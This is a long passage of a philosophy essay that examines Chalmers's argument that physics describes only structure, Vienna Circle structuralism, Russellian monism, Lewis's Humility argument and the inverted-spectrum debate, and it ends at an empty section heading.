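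Line 4 is about what people can deduce, and so far it agrees with Levine. To refute physicalism, Chalmers must add that any truth nobody can deduce from the complete physical truth is about something non-physical. Many physicalists reject this step. They say that pain and a brain state are one thing that we think about in two ways, like water and H₂O. Chalmers answers that a complete physical description would let us deduce that water is H₂O but not that a brain state is pain, so the physicalist has to assume the second identity. He argues that elsewhere in science, assumptions that nobody can derive from anything else are fundamental laws, and laws connect different things. He therefore thinks that these physicalists have found a law and call it an identity to save their view.

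Physicalists can reply that an identity needs no explanation. We can ask why the Roman orator Cicero was also called Tully, but not why Cicero is Tully. David Papineau (2011) argues that there seems to be a gap only because we have an intuitive conviction that dualism, the view that the mind is not physical, is true. Levine has added that a necessary identity between pain and a brain state would not be strange, because everything is necessarily identical with itself. In *Strong necessities and the mind–body problem*, Chalmers (2013) replies that explaining an identity means connecting two ways of thinking about the same thing. For example, an astronomer can explain why the same planet appears in the evening at some times of year and in the morning at others. No such explanation seems available for pain and the brain, and Chalmers thinks one must at least be possible if the identity is true.

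This last claim goes beyond his evidence. Other sciences have not needed unexplained identities, which is a good reason to be suspicious of one here. But physicalists can reply, as they do about Mary, that no description could connect the two ways of thinking about an experience. A physicalist who replies this way, however, has accepted that nobody will ever explain pain as physicists have explained heat, and many people became physicalists because they expected such an explanation.

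### Is physics purely structural?

Carnap used "structure" to mean only the logical pattern of relations. If Newman was right, a theory that was structural in this sense would imply little more than how many things there are, and nobody could deduce even the facts about a waterfall from it. Chalmers uses a richer sense. Daniel Stoljar quotes a definition in *Russellian Monism or Nagelian Monism?* on which a structural description is equivalent to a Ramsey sentence that keeps only words for logic, mathematics, laws of nature, space and time. Instead of using the word "charge", the physicist therefore says that there is some property whose bearers attract or repel one another according to a certain law.

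Chalmers keeps the word "law", and with it the notion of a cause. If a law is more than a regularity, the word means more than any logical pattern can express, and the Vienna authors would not have called it structural. So line 1 is plausible partly because Chalmers has a broad notion of structure. This doesn't harm the argument as long as nobody can deduce an experience from laws, causes and positions, but it leaves more for the other premises to establish.

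Alyssa Ney, a philosopher of physics, denies that physicists describe mass and charge only by how these properties make things behave. Physicists also represent a mass by a positive number without a direction, which she thinks tells us something about what mass is like in itself. Alter and Pereboom (2021), in *Russellian Monism and Structuralism About Physics*, answer that a mathematical description is structural in Chalmers's sense even if it mentions no relation between objects. They seem to be right. Physicists also represent temperature, measured from absolute zero, by a positive number without a direction, so this kind of description does not reveal what distinguishes mass from temperature.

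Mărăşoiu raises a more everyday objection. "A bowl of cherries is on the table" is a physical truth, he says, but nobody could fully translate it into the language of particles and fields. If a failure of translation is enough for dualism, we also need a dualism of cherry bowls and particles. But the argument is about deduction, which does not require translation. From the positions of all the particles, one could presumably deduce that a hollow object on the table contains small, round fruits. Perhaps one could not deduce how the cherries look and taste, but that is the same gap about experience.

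Alter and Pereboom show that the argument does not need line 1. If physicists one day describe something non-structural, we can set that part of physics aside and say only that nobody can deduce every truth about consciousness from the structural part. In this form, the argument threatens only those who believe that consciousness is nothing over and above structure, rather than everyone who believes that it is physical. Alter and Pereboom think that this narrower group includes many physicalists, perhaps most. Other physicalists can escape the argument by holding, as some Russellian monists do, that the physical world has a non-structural side that helps make up experience.

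### Triangles and velvet

Suppose that three points lie 3, 4 and 5 centimetres apart. These distances are relations, but we can deduce from them that the points form a right-angled triangle, since 3² + 4² = 5². The triangle has this shape in itself, whatever surrounds it. Stoljar uses this kind of case to show that truths about relations can imply truths that are not about relations. If "structural" means "relational", this counts against line 2 and raises the question of whether relations among nerve cells could determine how a pain feels.

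Derk Pereboom answers with an idea from Leibniz, who wrote in 1699 that extension is not basic but comes from the existence of many parts together. On Pereboom's view, the shape of a triangle is only relatively intrinsic, because the relations among its parts fully account for it. An intrinsic property is absolutely intrinsic if no relations among parts account for it. Pereboom counts everything except absolutely intrinsic properties as structural, so the triangle's shape is structural too, and Stoljar agrees that the example no longer threatens line 2. A technical flaw remains, because we can deduce "The Earth orbits the Sun or Anna is in pain" from "The Earth orbits the Sun", but nobody thinks this matters much.

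The repair makes line 3 harder to defend. Some truths about consciousness are clearly relational, such as that one pain is stronger than another, so the argument has to rely on others. Stoljar's example is that someone feels as if she were touching velvet. He considers it an open question whether relations among her parts account for this feeling, even if it is an intrinsic property of hers. Pereboom once argued that introspection presents such feelings as simple. Stoljar objects that nobody can discover by introspection whether one property depends on others, and he reports that Pereboom no longer endorses the argument. Pereboom also argued that we can conceive of all the relations without the feeling. Stoljar replies that if relations do account for the feeling, we cannot really conceive of this, so Pereboom assumes what he needs to prove.

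Stoljar is right that line 3 needs more support than introspection can give it. But his comparison with shapes also works against the physicalist. Anyone who knows the three distances and some geometry can see why the triangle must have a right angle, whereas nobody can see why a pattern of brain activity must feel like velvet. The triangle removes one general reason for thinking that relations could never account for a feeling, but it doesn't show how they do.

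### Space and the experiences it causes

A different objection uses Chalmers's own views against him. In *Constructing the World* (2012), he proposed as a first approximation that words for space stand for whatever properties normally cause our spatial experiences. "Square", for example, stands for the property that normally makes things look and feel square. This account helps him answer sceptics, because if "square" stood for some further property, for all we know nothing would have it and our experiences would have quite different causes.

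Stoljar objects that Chalmers allows spatial words in a structural description but defines those words in terms of experience. "Something is square" then implies that something normally causes certain experiences, which seems to be a truth about consciousness. So either we can deduce truths about consciousness from physics after all, or physics is not purely structural.

Luke Roelofs (2018), in *The Compatibility of the Structure-and-Dynamics Argument and Phenomenal Functionalism about Space*, points out that the simplest version of this deduction fails. Suppose certain mushrooms are the normal cause of a peculiar human experience. The same mushrooms could exist in a world without people, where nobody has the experience. Similarly, square things could exist in a world where nothing looks square to anyone. Stoljar therefore adds the premise that the properties of some object in the other world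 cause there what they normally cause here. This premise does not mention experience, but together with the definition of "square" it implies that experiences occur in the other world.

Melissa Ebbers extends the objection to another of Chalmers's arguments, which starts from the idea of a zombie, a creature physically just like a human being but without experience. She argues that if "electron" gets its meaning from what observers experience, it has no meaning in a world of zombies, so we could not coherently suppose that such a world was physically the same as ours.

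Roelofs restricts the premise to meet both objections. He asks what we can deduce about consciousness in a possible world from structural truths about that world alone, when our words keep the meanings they have in the actual world. Stoljar's extra premise compares two worlds, so the restriction excludes it. Ebbers's objection fails because we are the ones using the word "electron", just as geologists can use our words to describe the Earth before anyone spoke.

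Roelofs defends the restriction with an example about shapes. Suppose a certain shape belongs mostly to happy tortoises with a moral right not to be harmed, and we call it the T-shape. Suppose also that we know only that in some other world the T-shape belongs to whatever it mostly belongs to here. That sounds like a fact about shapes, yet it implies that the other world contains a happy tortoise with rights. We would not conclude that ethics can be deduced from geometry. We need a rule against such deductions whether or not we accept Chalmers's argument, so Roelofs's restriction is not ad hoc.

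In his reply, *Spatiotemporal Functionalism v. The Conceivability of Zombies*, Chalmers first points out that he doesn't need such a strong premise. A single truth about consciousness that nobody can deduce, such as that a certain dog is conscious, is enough to refute physicalism. Even if "square" refers to human experiences, we can't deduce anything about dogs' experiences from that. He also says that he never fully accepted the simple definition. He prefers one that mentions both the experiences that space causes and its role in how things move and interact. In a world of zombies, something would still play that role, which is enough for it to count as space.

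Finally, Chalmers separates everyday concepts of space and mass from those of physicists. We ordinarily think of mass partly in terms of how heavy things feel, whereas physicists think of it as whatever resists acceleration and takes part in gravitation. Both concepts pick out the same property, but only the everyday one involves experience. Chalmers uses the physicists' concepts in the argument against physicalism. This seems reasonable, since physicalism is a thesis about the world as physicists describe it.

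Stoljar replies to this move too. If we define even spatial words in terms of logic, mathematics and laws, we can describe the Earth before life only as containing objects whose properties are connected by certain laws. He thinks that someone could know all such truths and still not know that a volcano had erupted. Chalmers answers that many structural realists believe that physical truths are exactly of this kind, so Stoljar cannot simply assume that they are wrong. Chalmers could add that there is nothing more to an eruption than what it does, and that we could deduce from a sufficiently detailed description that something did all of this. But this addition relies on Levine's contrast between heat and pain, which the argument from structure was supposed to explain.

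### The same premise in Vienna

The manifesto makes a claim like line 1 about every science, whereas Chalmers makes it only about physics. He thinks a science of consciousness is possible, with principles that connect physical processes to experiences and mention the experiences explicitly. On the manifesto's view, such principles would have to be either structural or unscientific.

The two sides disagree about line 3. The manifesto treated felt redness as an experience and not knowledge, so there was no truth about it that anyone could fail to deduce. For Carnap, "Anna is in pain" ascribes a bodily condition to Anna, so we can deduce it from a complete physical description. He would have rejected as meaningless the conclusion that physics leaves out some further truth about her pain.

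In his paper, Levine imagines aliens who show every sign of feeling pain but have a hydraulic nervous system, in which certain valves open where our C-fibres would fire. Pain might be the firing of C-fibres, in which case the aliens do not feel it, or it might be a broader state that a creature is in if its C-fibres fire or its valves open. Levine cannot think of any evidence that would decide between these hypotheses. He concludes that if pain is a physical state, we could never find out which one it is, and he considers this a very undesirable consequence of physicalism. Carnap would have denied that there was anything to find out, since no evidence could settle the question.

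Carnap's answer would make the gap disappear, but it is hard to accept. A surgeon who had to operate on one of the aliens without an anaesthetic would want to know whether the alien would feel pain. Carnap could tell her to go by its behaviour, but she already knows how it behaves. His answer also depends on the Circle's principle about meaning, which Schlick had relaxed by 1936.

The manifesto faces another difficulty. Chalmers complains that physicalists who see nothing to explain beyond behaviour and brain function deny something obvious. Carnap, Hahn and Neurath granted that people experience redness, so this complaint does not quite apply to them. But if people do experience redness, then it is true that they do, and this truth seems to be the kind that line 3 requires.

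### A problem inherited from the 1920s?

The argument begins so close to the Vienna position that the gap itself may come from there. Paul Livingston, in *Philosophical History and the Problem of Consciousness*, argues that present-day philosophers took over two ideas from the 1920s that were developed to fit together. One is that explaining something means placing it in a network of relations. The other is that experience consists of immediate contents, which such a network connects but does not describe. Anyone who accepts both will find that explanations leave experience out.

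Livingston finds the first idea in Carnap's 1928 claim that every scientific statement can be restated as one about structure. Physicalists today explain things by their place in a network of physical causes. Functionalists, who define a mental state by its causes and effects, explain pain by its connections with injuries, other mental states and behaviour. Livingston calls both kinds of explanation structuralist, in contrast to explanations that trace a thing's origins or tell a story about it.

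For the second idea, Livingston goes back to the American philosopher C. I. Lewis, who had dismissed as idle speculation the question of whether two people see the same green. Charles Sanders Peirce had used the word "quale" as early as 1867 for what is immediately given in experience, and William James used it from the 1870s for qualities such as the whiteness found in both today's snow and yesterday's cloud. But Livingston thinks Lewis influenced the present debate most directly.

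Lewis wrote about qualia in 1929, the year of the manifesto. Qualia, for him, are what remains of experience when we take away the interpretation that we add with concepts. They have no names in ordinary language, so we have to use phrases such as "looks like". We can identify a quale only by its relations, for instance by the conditions under which it returns. Lewis argued that only the pattern of relations matters for communication, and that replacing one quale with another throughout a person's experience would not change what she did or how she dealt with other people.

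Lewis thought that we cannot describe a quale, or even conceive of it, apart from its relations. Schlick said something very similar about content three years later. Livingston hears an echo of Lewis's view in a 1996 passage where Chalmers says that physical explanations suit structure and function, then asks why all this structure and function should give rise to experience. But Chalmers uses the idea differently. For Lewis, qualia were abstractions, the last stage in an analysis of knowledge. Chalmers needs truths about experienced qualities that go beyond their relations, and he treats these truths as facts that a theory of the world has to explain. If Livingston is right about the ancestry, the problem arose only when philosophers kept Lewis's qualia but dropped his view that there is nothing to say about them.

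Livingston thinks the history can remind philosophers why they adopted these concepts and so encourage them to reconsider them, but he doesn't claim that it makes the gap disappear. It is less clear what should replace the concepts. Biologists can explain how some animals came to tell red from green, but this account of origins doesn't explain why red looks as it does.

The explanatory gap also predates the Vienna Circle. Levine credits it to John Locke, who wrote in 1690 that the motions of particles bear no intelligible relation to the ideas they produce in us, and that God had simply chosen to attach one to the other. Chalmers traces the structural view of matter to Galileo and Descartes, who moved colours and other qualities out of the physical world and into the mind. Critics of Livingston add that the roots of functionalism may go back to Aristotle, and that philosophers in the tradition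 of David Hume analysed the mind in terms of causes independently of the Vienna Circle. They also doubt that ideas about explanation and logical form were the main motive. Many philosophers of mind worried mostly about what exists and how anything non-physical could move a body if every movement already has a physical cause.

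## Whether something non-structural underlies what physics describes

If physics describes only structure, there may be more to matter than physicists describe, and experience may be part of what they leave out. This idea appeals to philosophers who find Chalmers's argument convincing but do not want to posit a non-physical mind and then have to explain how it moves a physical body. Its supporters hold that relations need things with a nature of their own to stand in them, and that each of us knows such a nature in one case, our own experience.

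Physicists explain mass as resistance to acceleration by a force, and a force as whatever accelerates masses. In 1996 Chalmers said that this kind of description pictures the world as a giant causal flux but doesn't tell us what the causation relates. Leibniz had made a similar complaint about Descartes, who thought matter was nothing but extension. Leibniz argued that if a thing's extension always comes from its parts, and their extension from further parts, the description never reaches what underlies the extension. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russellian Monism* adds that Kant also found only relations in matter and thought we could know very little about what lies behind them. Schopenhauer thought we do know what lies behind them, because each of us finds it in himself as will.

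Descriptions that define things only in terms of one another can still be informative, as Carnap's railway map shows, so their circularity alone does not prove that hidden intrinsic natures exist. But such natures would solve the collapse problem, because they would distinguish a physical world from a mathematical pattern with the same structure.

### What the physiologist sees

In *The Analysis of Matter*, Bertrand Russell argued that our perceptions are in our heads. When a person sees a star, its light enters the eye, a signal travels along the optic nerve, and the person then sees a bright point. Russell placed the bright point in the person's head because it comes at the end of this chain. It cannot be the star, which may have stopped shining long ago.

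Suppose that a physiologist opens the stargazer's skull and sees a grey, wet mass. Light has travelled from the brain to the physiologist's eye, so by the same reasoning what he sees is a percept in his own head. He knows the stargazer's brain only through its effects on him, and how it looks to him does not tell him what its events are like in themselves. The stargazer's percept of a bright point could therefore be one of those events, even though the brain looks nothing like a bright point. Russell concluded that percepts are events in the brain, and that we know these events from within. He wrote in 1959 that physics gives us equations for how events change, but that "physics is silent" about what changes.

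Russell's reply to Newman depends on this claim, because percepts can overlap with unperceived events only if they are somewhere in the physical world.

The argument removes an obstacle, but it does not show that percepts are brain events. A dualist can accept the whole chain and say that the last brain event causes an experience that is nowhere in space. Russell's view also concerned brains, and saying that electrons have a nature akin to experience is a further step. Howell (2014) considers it unclear whether Russell ever held the theory that now bears his name. The astronomer Arthur Eddington went further in 1928. He said that physicists know atoms only through instrument readings, but that he had an insight into his own brain beyond the readings. He expected the background of all other readings to be continuous with what he found there. He was generalising from a single case, and a living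 brain is hardly typical of matter.

### Feigl's two ways of knowing one event

Herbert Feigl studied in Vienna from 1922 under Schlick and Hahn, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Herbert Feigl*. He had already come across the view that mind and body are one in the work of the philosopher Alois Riehl, and then in Schlick's. So Schlick had held a view of this kind before the Vienna Circle formed and called such views metaphysics.

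Feigl defended this view in a long essay, *The "Mental" and the "Physical"* (1958), which treats the relation between mind and body as a set of genuine problems, some scientific and some philosophical, and no longer mainly as a product of confused language. He compared philosophers who dismiss the problem to patients who repress a conflict, only for it to return as a symptom. For the philosophers, the symptom is a contradiction. Feigl wrote that a doctor who asks about a chest pain can treat it as a question about behaviour, but the patient has the pain. We can still ask how that pain is related to the state of the patient's nerves.

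Feigl answered that they are one event, which we know in two ways. The patient knows it by acquaintance, by having it, and the physiologist knows it by description, through instruments and theories. In *The So Called Identity Theory*, Karl Popper suggests that the physiologist might describe a large number of neurons all producing certain transmitter molecules in a peculiar rhythm. Rojas Lizama (2022) reports that Feigl still based his account on two languages in 1934 but had based it on two kinds of knowledge by 1958. This took him away from Carnap. If the difference were only one of language, the patient's words could be translated into the physiologist's without loss, but on Feigl's later account the patient knows by acquaintance what the physiologist can only describe.

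In April 1954 Feigl asked Albert Einstein whether a perfect physical representation of the universe would leave out the qualities of experience, which they called the universe's "internal illumination". Einstein replied that without it the world would be nothing but a pile of dirt. Feigl took this to mean that a physical account could be complete in one way and incomplete in another, but he found it very hard to say how without contradicting himself.

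In a 1967 postscript, Feigl wrote that Russell and Schlick were essentially right that our knowledge of the physical world is purely structural. He agreed with the manifesto that blind scientists could arrive at the same physics as everyone else. He reasoned that the meaning of a physical concept does not depend on which sense supplies the readings, whereas "red" and "sad" are mere labels for the qualities they name. But he conceded that such labels have no place in theoretical natural science, and that he knew of no completely successful solution, including his own.

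The connection between the label and the description troubled him most. If scientists discover that a certain pain is a certain brain process, as chemists discovered that table salt is sodium chloride, they seem to need an extra law that links the two but is unconnected to the rest of science. Feigl thought such "danglers" were harmless, because his Martian could explain everything people do without them. But a dualist who thinks that experience has no effects can say the same. The Martian's success shows that one can explain behaviour without mentioning felt qualities, but it doesn't show that these qualities are brain processes.

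### Maxwell turns Kripke's argument around

Grover Maxwell worked with Feigl in Minnesota and connected Feigl's theory with structural realism. In *Structural realism and the meaning of theoretical terms* (1970) and related papers, he used Ramsey sentences to explain how we can refer to things we cannot observe. As Demopoulos and Friedman note, he also stressed that Russell's book had anticipated this account of theories. A Ramsey sentence states that some property plays a certain role, and Maxwell added that in the brain, this property may be one that we feel.

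In 1978 Maxwell used this idea to answer Kripke, who had found no way to explain away the apparent possibility of C-fibres firing without pain. He argued that Kripke should have looked at the term "the firing of C-fibres" rather than "pain" in the statement "Pain is the firing of C-fibres". We know the firing of C-fibres only by its causes, effects and structure, just as people once knew heat only by what it did. When we seem to imagine C-fibres firing without pain, we are imagining a different event in the role that pain actually has.

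Maxwell's elegant reply uses Kripke's own method, but Cutter's *Against the Middle Ground* finds a gap in it. Even if neuroscientists do not know the inner nature of C-fibres, they know that C-fibres consist of cells. If pain is the firing of C-fibres, then nothing without parts can be in pain. Yet we can apparently imagine a ghost that has no parts and feels what we feel. Our ignorance of hidden natures does not explain why we can imagine this, because the ghost lacks structure that we know C-fibres have. Maxwell could plausibly say that pain has parts we do not notice when we feel it, but then we do not learn everything about its nature by feeling it.

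### Russellian monism

In 1997 Chalmers gave the name Russellian monism to a family of views that grew out of this work. The family shares three theses:

- Physics describes only structure.
- There are intrinsic properties that underlie this structure.
- These properties constitute experience, either alone or together with structure.

Philosophers call the underlying properties "quiddities" or "inscrutables". They usually explain the idea by comparison with a ball. Just as a ball tends to roll because it is round, an electron is supposed to tend to repel other electrons because of some intrinsic property. A dualist who thinks that matter has hidden properties unrelated to the mind can accept the first two theses without the third.

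On the panpsychist version, the underlying properties are themselves experiences. Its defenders think there is something it is like to be an electron, perhaps something utterly unfamiliar, but they do not think that electrons feel pain or see red. On the protophenomenal version, electrons feel nothing, but they have special properties that make up an experience when arranged in the right way. The physicalist version, usually a form of the protophenomenal one, counts these special properties as physical.

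Like panprotopsychists, most ordinary physicalists think that things without feeling make up things with feeling. To distinguish the two views, Chalmers requires that protophenomenal properties be non-structural, and that someone who knew all about them and their arrangement could deduce the resulting experience.

If the theory is true, Mary's lectures taught her only the structure of colour vision, and what she learns outside the room may be a further physical truth. When we imagine a zombie, we imagine a copy of a person's structure without what underlies it. On this theory, experience is also a physical cause, since the properties that constitute it are the ones that make electrons and everything else behave as they do.

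Physicalists have trouble saying what the special properties are. Derk Pereboom has suggested perfect solidity, which John Locke thought explains why two bodies cannot occupy the same place. But Mary could presumably understand solidity in her room, so it doesn't seem to be what her lectures left out. Sam Coleman suggests qualities much like the redness we see, except that they can occur without anyone experiencing them. These are better suited to explain Mary's ignorance, but they are physical only in a broad sense of the word.

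Barbara Montero defends the generous use. She thinks a basic property is objectionable to a physicalist if it suggests that the world was made with minds in view, and that the underlying properties are not objectionable in this way because they support everything physical. Morris (2016), in *Russellian Physicalism, Bare Structure, and Swapped Inscrutables*, doubts this. Many Russellian monists allow that the same structure could exist with different underlying properties or with none. In that case, Morris argues, God could have made the whole world of physics without the underlying properties it actually has, and would have needed them only to add experience.

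Alter and Coleman, in *Russellian Physicalism and Protophenomenal Properties*, answer that what a property is needed for does not determine what it is. Urbain Le Verrier identified Neptune as the cause of irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but disturbing Uranus is not what makes Neptune the planet it is. This is a good answer to Morris's inference, but it does not bring the view much closer to the physicalism of people who hoped that physics and biology would explain the mind, since no physicist or biologist has described these properties.

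### A hundred feelings and one more

The oldest objection to the panpsychist version comes from William James. In 1890 he imagined a hundred feelings packed as close together as possible. Each would stay "shut in its own skin", and any feeling that belonged to the whole group would be a hundred-and-first, which nobody could deduce from the others. It is similarly unclear how the experiences of the particles in a brain could add up to one person's experience of blue. Some panpsychists start from an experience of the whole cosmos, but they then have to explain how it divides into the experiences of separate people. The protophenomenal version has to explain how properties that are not experiences could combine to form an experience.

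Pereboom replies with an idea from Leibniz, that an experience may have parts we do not notice. A taste can seem simple although it combines sweet, sour and salty. The reply shows that an experience of blue could be made of simpler elements even if it does not seem so. It does not explain how the elements make up the experience, and in the taste example the ingredients are already tastes that belong to one person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many philosophers consider the problem serious and unsolved. Chalmers has said that a reasonable solution would immediately make this the most promising approach to the mind–body problem.

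Amy Kind objects that Russellian monism does not settle whether consciousness is a basic part of the world. The panpsychist version implies that it is, while the protophenomenal version implies that it is not, so the old dispute starts again. Alter and Coleman reply that the theory offers only a better framework for the dispute. That would be less than the theory was supposed to do, which was to show how experience fits into nature.

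### Along for the ride

Suppose that a kind of redness underlies negative charge. Howell asks us to imagine another world with the same laws of motion, in which a kind of greenness underlies it instead. (Red and green stand in for properties we cannot name.) Everything there would move as it does here. Howell concludes that the underlying properties are "just along for the causal ride". If so, Russellian monism does no better than the view that experience has no effects.

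Alter and Coleman (2019), in *Russellian Monism and Mental Causation*, distinguish two things Howell could mean by calling a swap possible. If he means that it could happen under the actual laws of nature, Russellian monists should deny it. If he means only that it could happen under other laws, nothing follows about what causes what in our world, because a cause need not be connected with its effect in every possible world. Some Russellian monists deny that such a swap is possible at all.

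A key illustrates both the strength and the limit of the first reply. A brass key opens a door even though a steel key of the same shape would have opened it too. But the key's shape and hardness, not the brass, explain why the door opened. Howell's example suggests that the felt character of an underlying property is like the brass. Alter and Coleman show that the property can be a cause, but that may not satisfy someone who wants an account in which pain makes people cry out *because of how it feels*.

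### Is anything hidden?

Alyssa Ney and Eric Hiddleston challenge the distinction between what physics describes and what underlies it. Ney thinks that physicists already tell us something about mass in itself, and that there may be nothing further beneath it. In *Dispositional and categorical properties, and Russellian Monism*, Hiddleston argues that the same properties fill both roles. On his view, mass is both what makes a body hard to accelerate and what the body is like, so there is no second property behind mass that physicists miss.

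Torin Alter and Pereboom answer that Russellian monists, like Chalmers, can do without the first thesis. They need only hold that some intrinsic properties go beyond structure and help constitute experience, which allows for the possibility that physicists describe some of these properties.

The answer makes the theory harder to refute but weakens its explanation of Mary's ignorance. Russellian monists explained that ignorance by saying that physics leaves the underlying properties out. If physicists do describe them, Mary had already read about them in her room. Alter and Pereboom could say that words such as "mass" refer to these properties without conveying what they are like. This reply is consistent, but it brings back a milder version of the first thesis, and Hiddleston can deny that there is anything left to convey.

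### Can one stop halfway?

Cutter argues that nobody who rejects physicalism for the usual reasons should stop at Russellian monism. Those who use zombies against physicalism assume that no truth about structure lets us deduce a truth about experience, and that whatever we can coherently conceive is possible. Cutter finds other gaps that seem just as convincing:

- Truths about the experiences of some subjects do not let us deduce that there is a further subject. If we knew that every cell in a bat had experiences, we would still not know whether the bat did.
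- Truths about a system's parts and their arrangement do not let us deduce that the whole is conscious, whatever the parts are like.
- Truths that do not mention the experience of yellow do not let us deduce that anyone has it, and electrons surely do not have it.

The first gap is a problem for the panpsychist version, and the other two are problems for every version. Anyone who infers that zombies are possible because they are conceivable should also accept that zombies could exist whose particles have all the underlying properties of ours, and should therefore become a dualist. Without that inference, there is no need to give up ordinary physicalism.

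Russellian monists can plead ignorance, since nobody knows what the underlying properties are like. Cutter replies that physicalists can say the same about undiscovered physics. The physicalist's plea is somewhat weaker, though, because we know in advance what kind of thing a new structural truth would be, and Alter points out that Mary could learn any such truth from black-and-white books. She might not be able to learn truths about the underlying properties that way, so we are less able to judge what follows from them. This helps the monist with the gap about yellow more than with the first two, which seem convincing whatever the parts are like.

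Cutter's argument therefore weakens the most popular reason for Russellian monism, but not every reason. Feigl started from the conviction that pain is real, that it has effects, and that science should not describe two separate worlds, rather than from arguments about zombies.

### Lewis on what we can never know

David Lewis accepted the second thesis and drew a gloomier conclusion from it. Imagine that physicists have found the complete and final theory. It contains names for the fundamental properties, and if we replace these with variables, we get its Ramsey sentence. Suppose for simplicity that there are only two such properties:

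There are properties *X* and *Y* such that things with *X* repel one another and things with *Y* attract one another.

If property *A* plays the first role and *B* the second, the Ramsey sentence is true. It is equally true in a world where *B* plays the first role and *A* the second. Every instrument would give the same readings in both worlds, so our evidence supports the Ramsey sentence but cannot determine which property plays which role. Lewis called this conclusion Humility. Leuenberger writes in *Humility and Constraints on O-Language* that if Humility is true, science could never fulfil its ambition to discover the fundamental properties. In *Lewis's argument for Humility*, Schwarz calls the argument perhaps the most puzzling that Lewis ever gave.

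*Three Arguments For Humility* compares Lewis's argument to the sceptic's argument that we might be dreaming. We can reply to the sceptic that a world of real tables explains our experience better than a dream does. This reply fails against Lewis, because the two worlds in the example explain the readings equally well. A critic has to deny that the swap makes sense, for instance by holding that being charge is nothing more than playing the role of charge.

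Lewis mentioned a possible exception. Majeed (2020), in *Ramseyan humility*, explains that the exception requires two assumptions: that all fundamental properties are qualities of experience, and that we can identify such a quality by having it. Lewis, a physicalist, accepted neither, but panpsychists who accept both can claim to know what he thought unknowable.

Howell uses the same swap as Lewis, and it raises a problem for the exception. If somebody swapped the properties in Anna's brain while all its structure stayed the same, she would still say exactly what she says now, including that she knows her experience from within. Russellian monists must hold that she would know something different. They already believe this about experience, but they cannot cite anything she says as evidence for it.

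### Three answers and a refusal

Ontic structural realists such as Ladyman and Ross accept that physics describes only structure and deny that anything underlies that structure. Apart from their arguments from quantum physics, they can appeal to Lewis's own result. If a property could be exchanged for another without any effect on observation, it contributes nothing to science, and they see no reason to believe in it. Lewis would say that the world may well contain differences that nobody can detect. In 2025 Van der Merwe proposed that something unknowable beyond structure accounts for the regularities physicists find, which is closer to Lewis's view than to that of the ontic structural realists.

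Carnap and Neurath would have refused to say whether electrons have an inner experience, an unknowable nature or nothing beyond their structure, just as the Vienna Circle refused in its manifesto to take a side on essences. Instruments give the same readings in all three cases, and Carnap and Neurath could have used Lewis's argument as a proof that no test can settle the question.

Russellian monists, unlike Lewis, can reply that they have evidence because they have experiences. Carnap would have answered that such evidence means nothing to anyone else unless it is about the body. Feigl had heard this answer in Vienna and came to think it was a way of repressing the problem.

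Schlick is harder to classify. He thought the content that fills the empty frame of a theory is the observers' own. This resembles Russellian monism, but he did not say that electrons have content of their own, and by his standards nobody could say it.

Ladyman and Ross's refusal to posit anything non-structural is most convincing for electrons, because nobody has experience of being one. It is less convincing for the person with chest pain, who does not have to infer that her pain has a felt quality. Carnap would leave her case open, but Ladyman and Ross cannot, because if nothing exists except structure, the way her pain feels must itself be a matter of relations.

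## Whether experienced qualities are themselves relational

Schlick thought nobody could state anything about the content of an experience, whereas Chalmers expects a theory of the world to explain it. But both assumed the redness a person sees is more than its place among the other colours. Chalmers needs this assumption for his premise that some truths about consciousness are not purely structural. If redness were only a place in an order, the fact that physicists describe only structure would not prevent them from explaining it.

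Chalmers concedes that experience also has a structure and that ordinary science can explain it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Hard Problem of Consciousness* classes the structure of consciousness as one of the "easy problems" and why there is any consciousness at all as the hard one. Chalmers's example in 1995 was colour. The colours people see vary in three dimensions, and neuroscientists can hope to explain this from the way the brain processes light. He thought this explanation would still not cover what red is like, because the same structure could come with different qualities. He supported this with the inverted spectrum, a thought experiment in which two people agree in every judgement about colours but experience them differently.

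### A map made from comparisons

A similarity space is a map of experienced qualities on which distance stands for how different they seem. To make one, a psychologist shows people two colours at a time and asks how different they look, for example from 0 ("very similar") to 7 ("very different"). A computer then calculates positions whose distances fit the answers, as in Shepard and Cooper's study of colour names. The table gives invented ratings for four colours.

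| Pair | Square space | Lopsided space | Lopsided space with red and green swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| red–yellow | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| yellow–green | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| green–blue | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| blue–red | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| red–green | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| yellow–blue | 7 | 7 | 7 |

In the square space, each colour is 5 away from its two neighbours and 7 away from the colour at the opposite corner. Suppose that Anna's colours form this square, and that Ben has the same four experiences, but tomatoes look to him the way grass looks to Anna, and grass looks to him the way tomatoes look to her. He learned the word "red" from tomatoes, so he calls them red, as she does. Swapping red and green in the square leaves every distance the same, so Ben's ratings also match Anna's. John Locke described a case like this in the seventeenth century. In *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, the philosopher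 Keith Allen asks whether we could ever find out that two people differed in this way.

If Ben's case is possible, his experiences have the same structure as Anna's without being the same experiences, so an experienced quality cannot simply be its place in the structure. The argument doesn't require anyone like Ben to exist.

### Hardin's reply

The philosopher C. L. Hardin argued in *Color for Philosophers* (1988) that the colours people see do not form a symmetrical figure like the square. We can distinguish more hues between red and blue than between yellow and green. Yellow becomes brown when darkened, which looks like a different colour, whereas darkened blue still looks blue.

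In the table's lopsided space, no rearrangement of the four colours preserves all the distances. If Ben's red and green are swapped in this space, he gives the ratings in the last column. He judges tomatoes to be closer in colour to lemons than grass is, while everyone else judges the opposite. A psychologist could notice this difference without relying on his use of the word "red".

Hardin's reply is a good answer to the story about Ben, but it does not establish that a quality is nothing more than its place. Sydney Shoemaker pointed out that there could be creatures whose colours do form a symmetrical space. If two such creatures could differ as Anna and Ben were supposed to, then qualities in general are not just places, whatever human colours are like. Ben might also have four qualities that Anna has never experienced, at the same distances from one another as her red, yellow, green and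 blue. Lopsidedness doesn't rule this out, because it only rules out rearranging the same qualities. The psychologist Stephen Palmer concluded more generally in 1999 that behavioural experiments can determine people's experiences only up to isomorphism.

Still, Hardin makes the argument less compelling. The swap seemed possible partly because we know what both red and green are like and can imagine tomatoes looking green. Nobody can imagine four wholly unfamiliar colours in the same way. Someone who still insists that Ben might have them is assuming that there is more to a quality than its place, which the story was supposed to support.

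### Qualities as places

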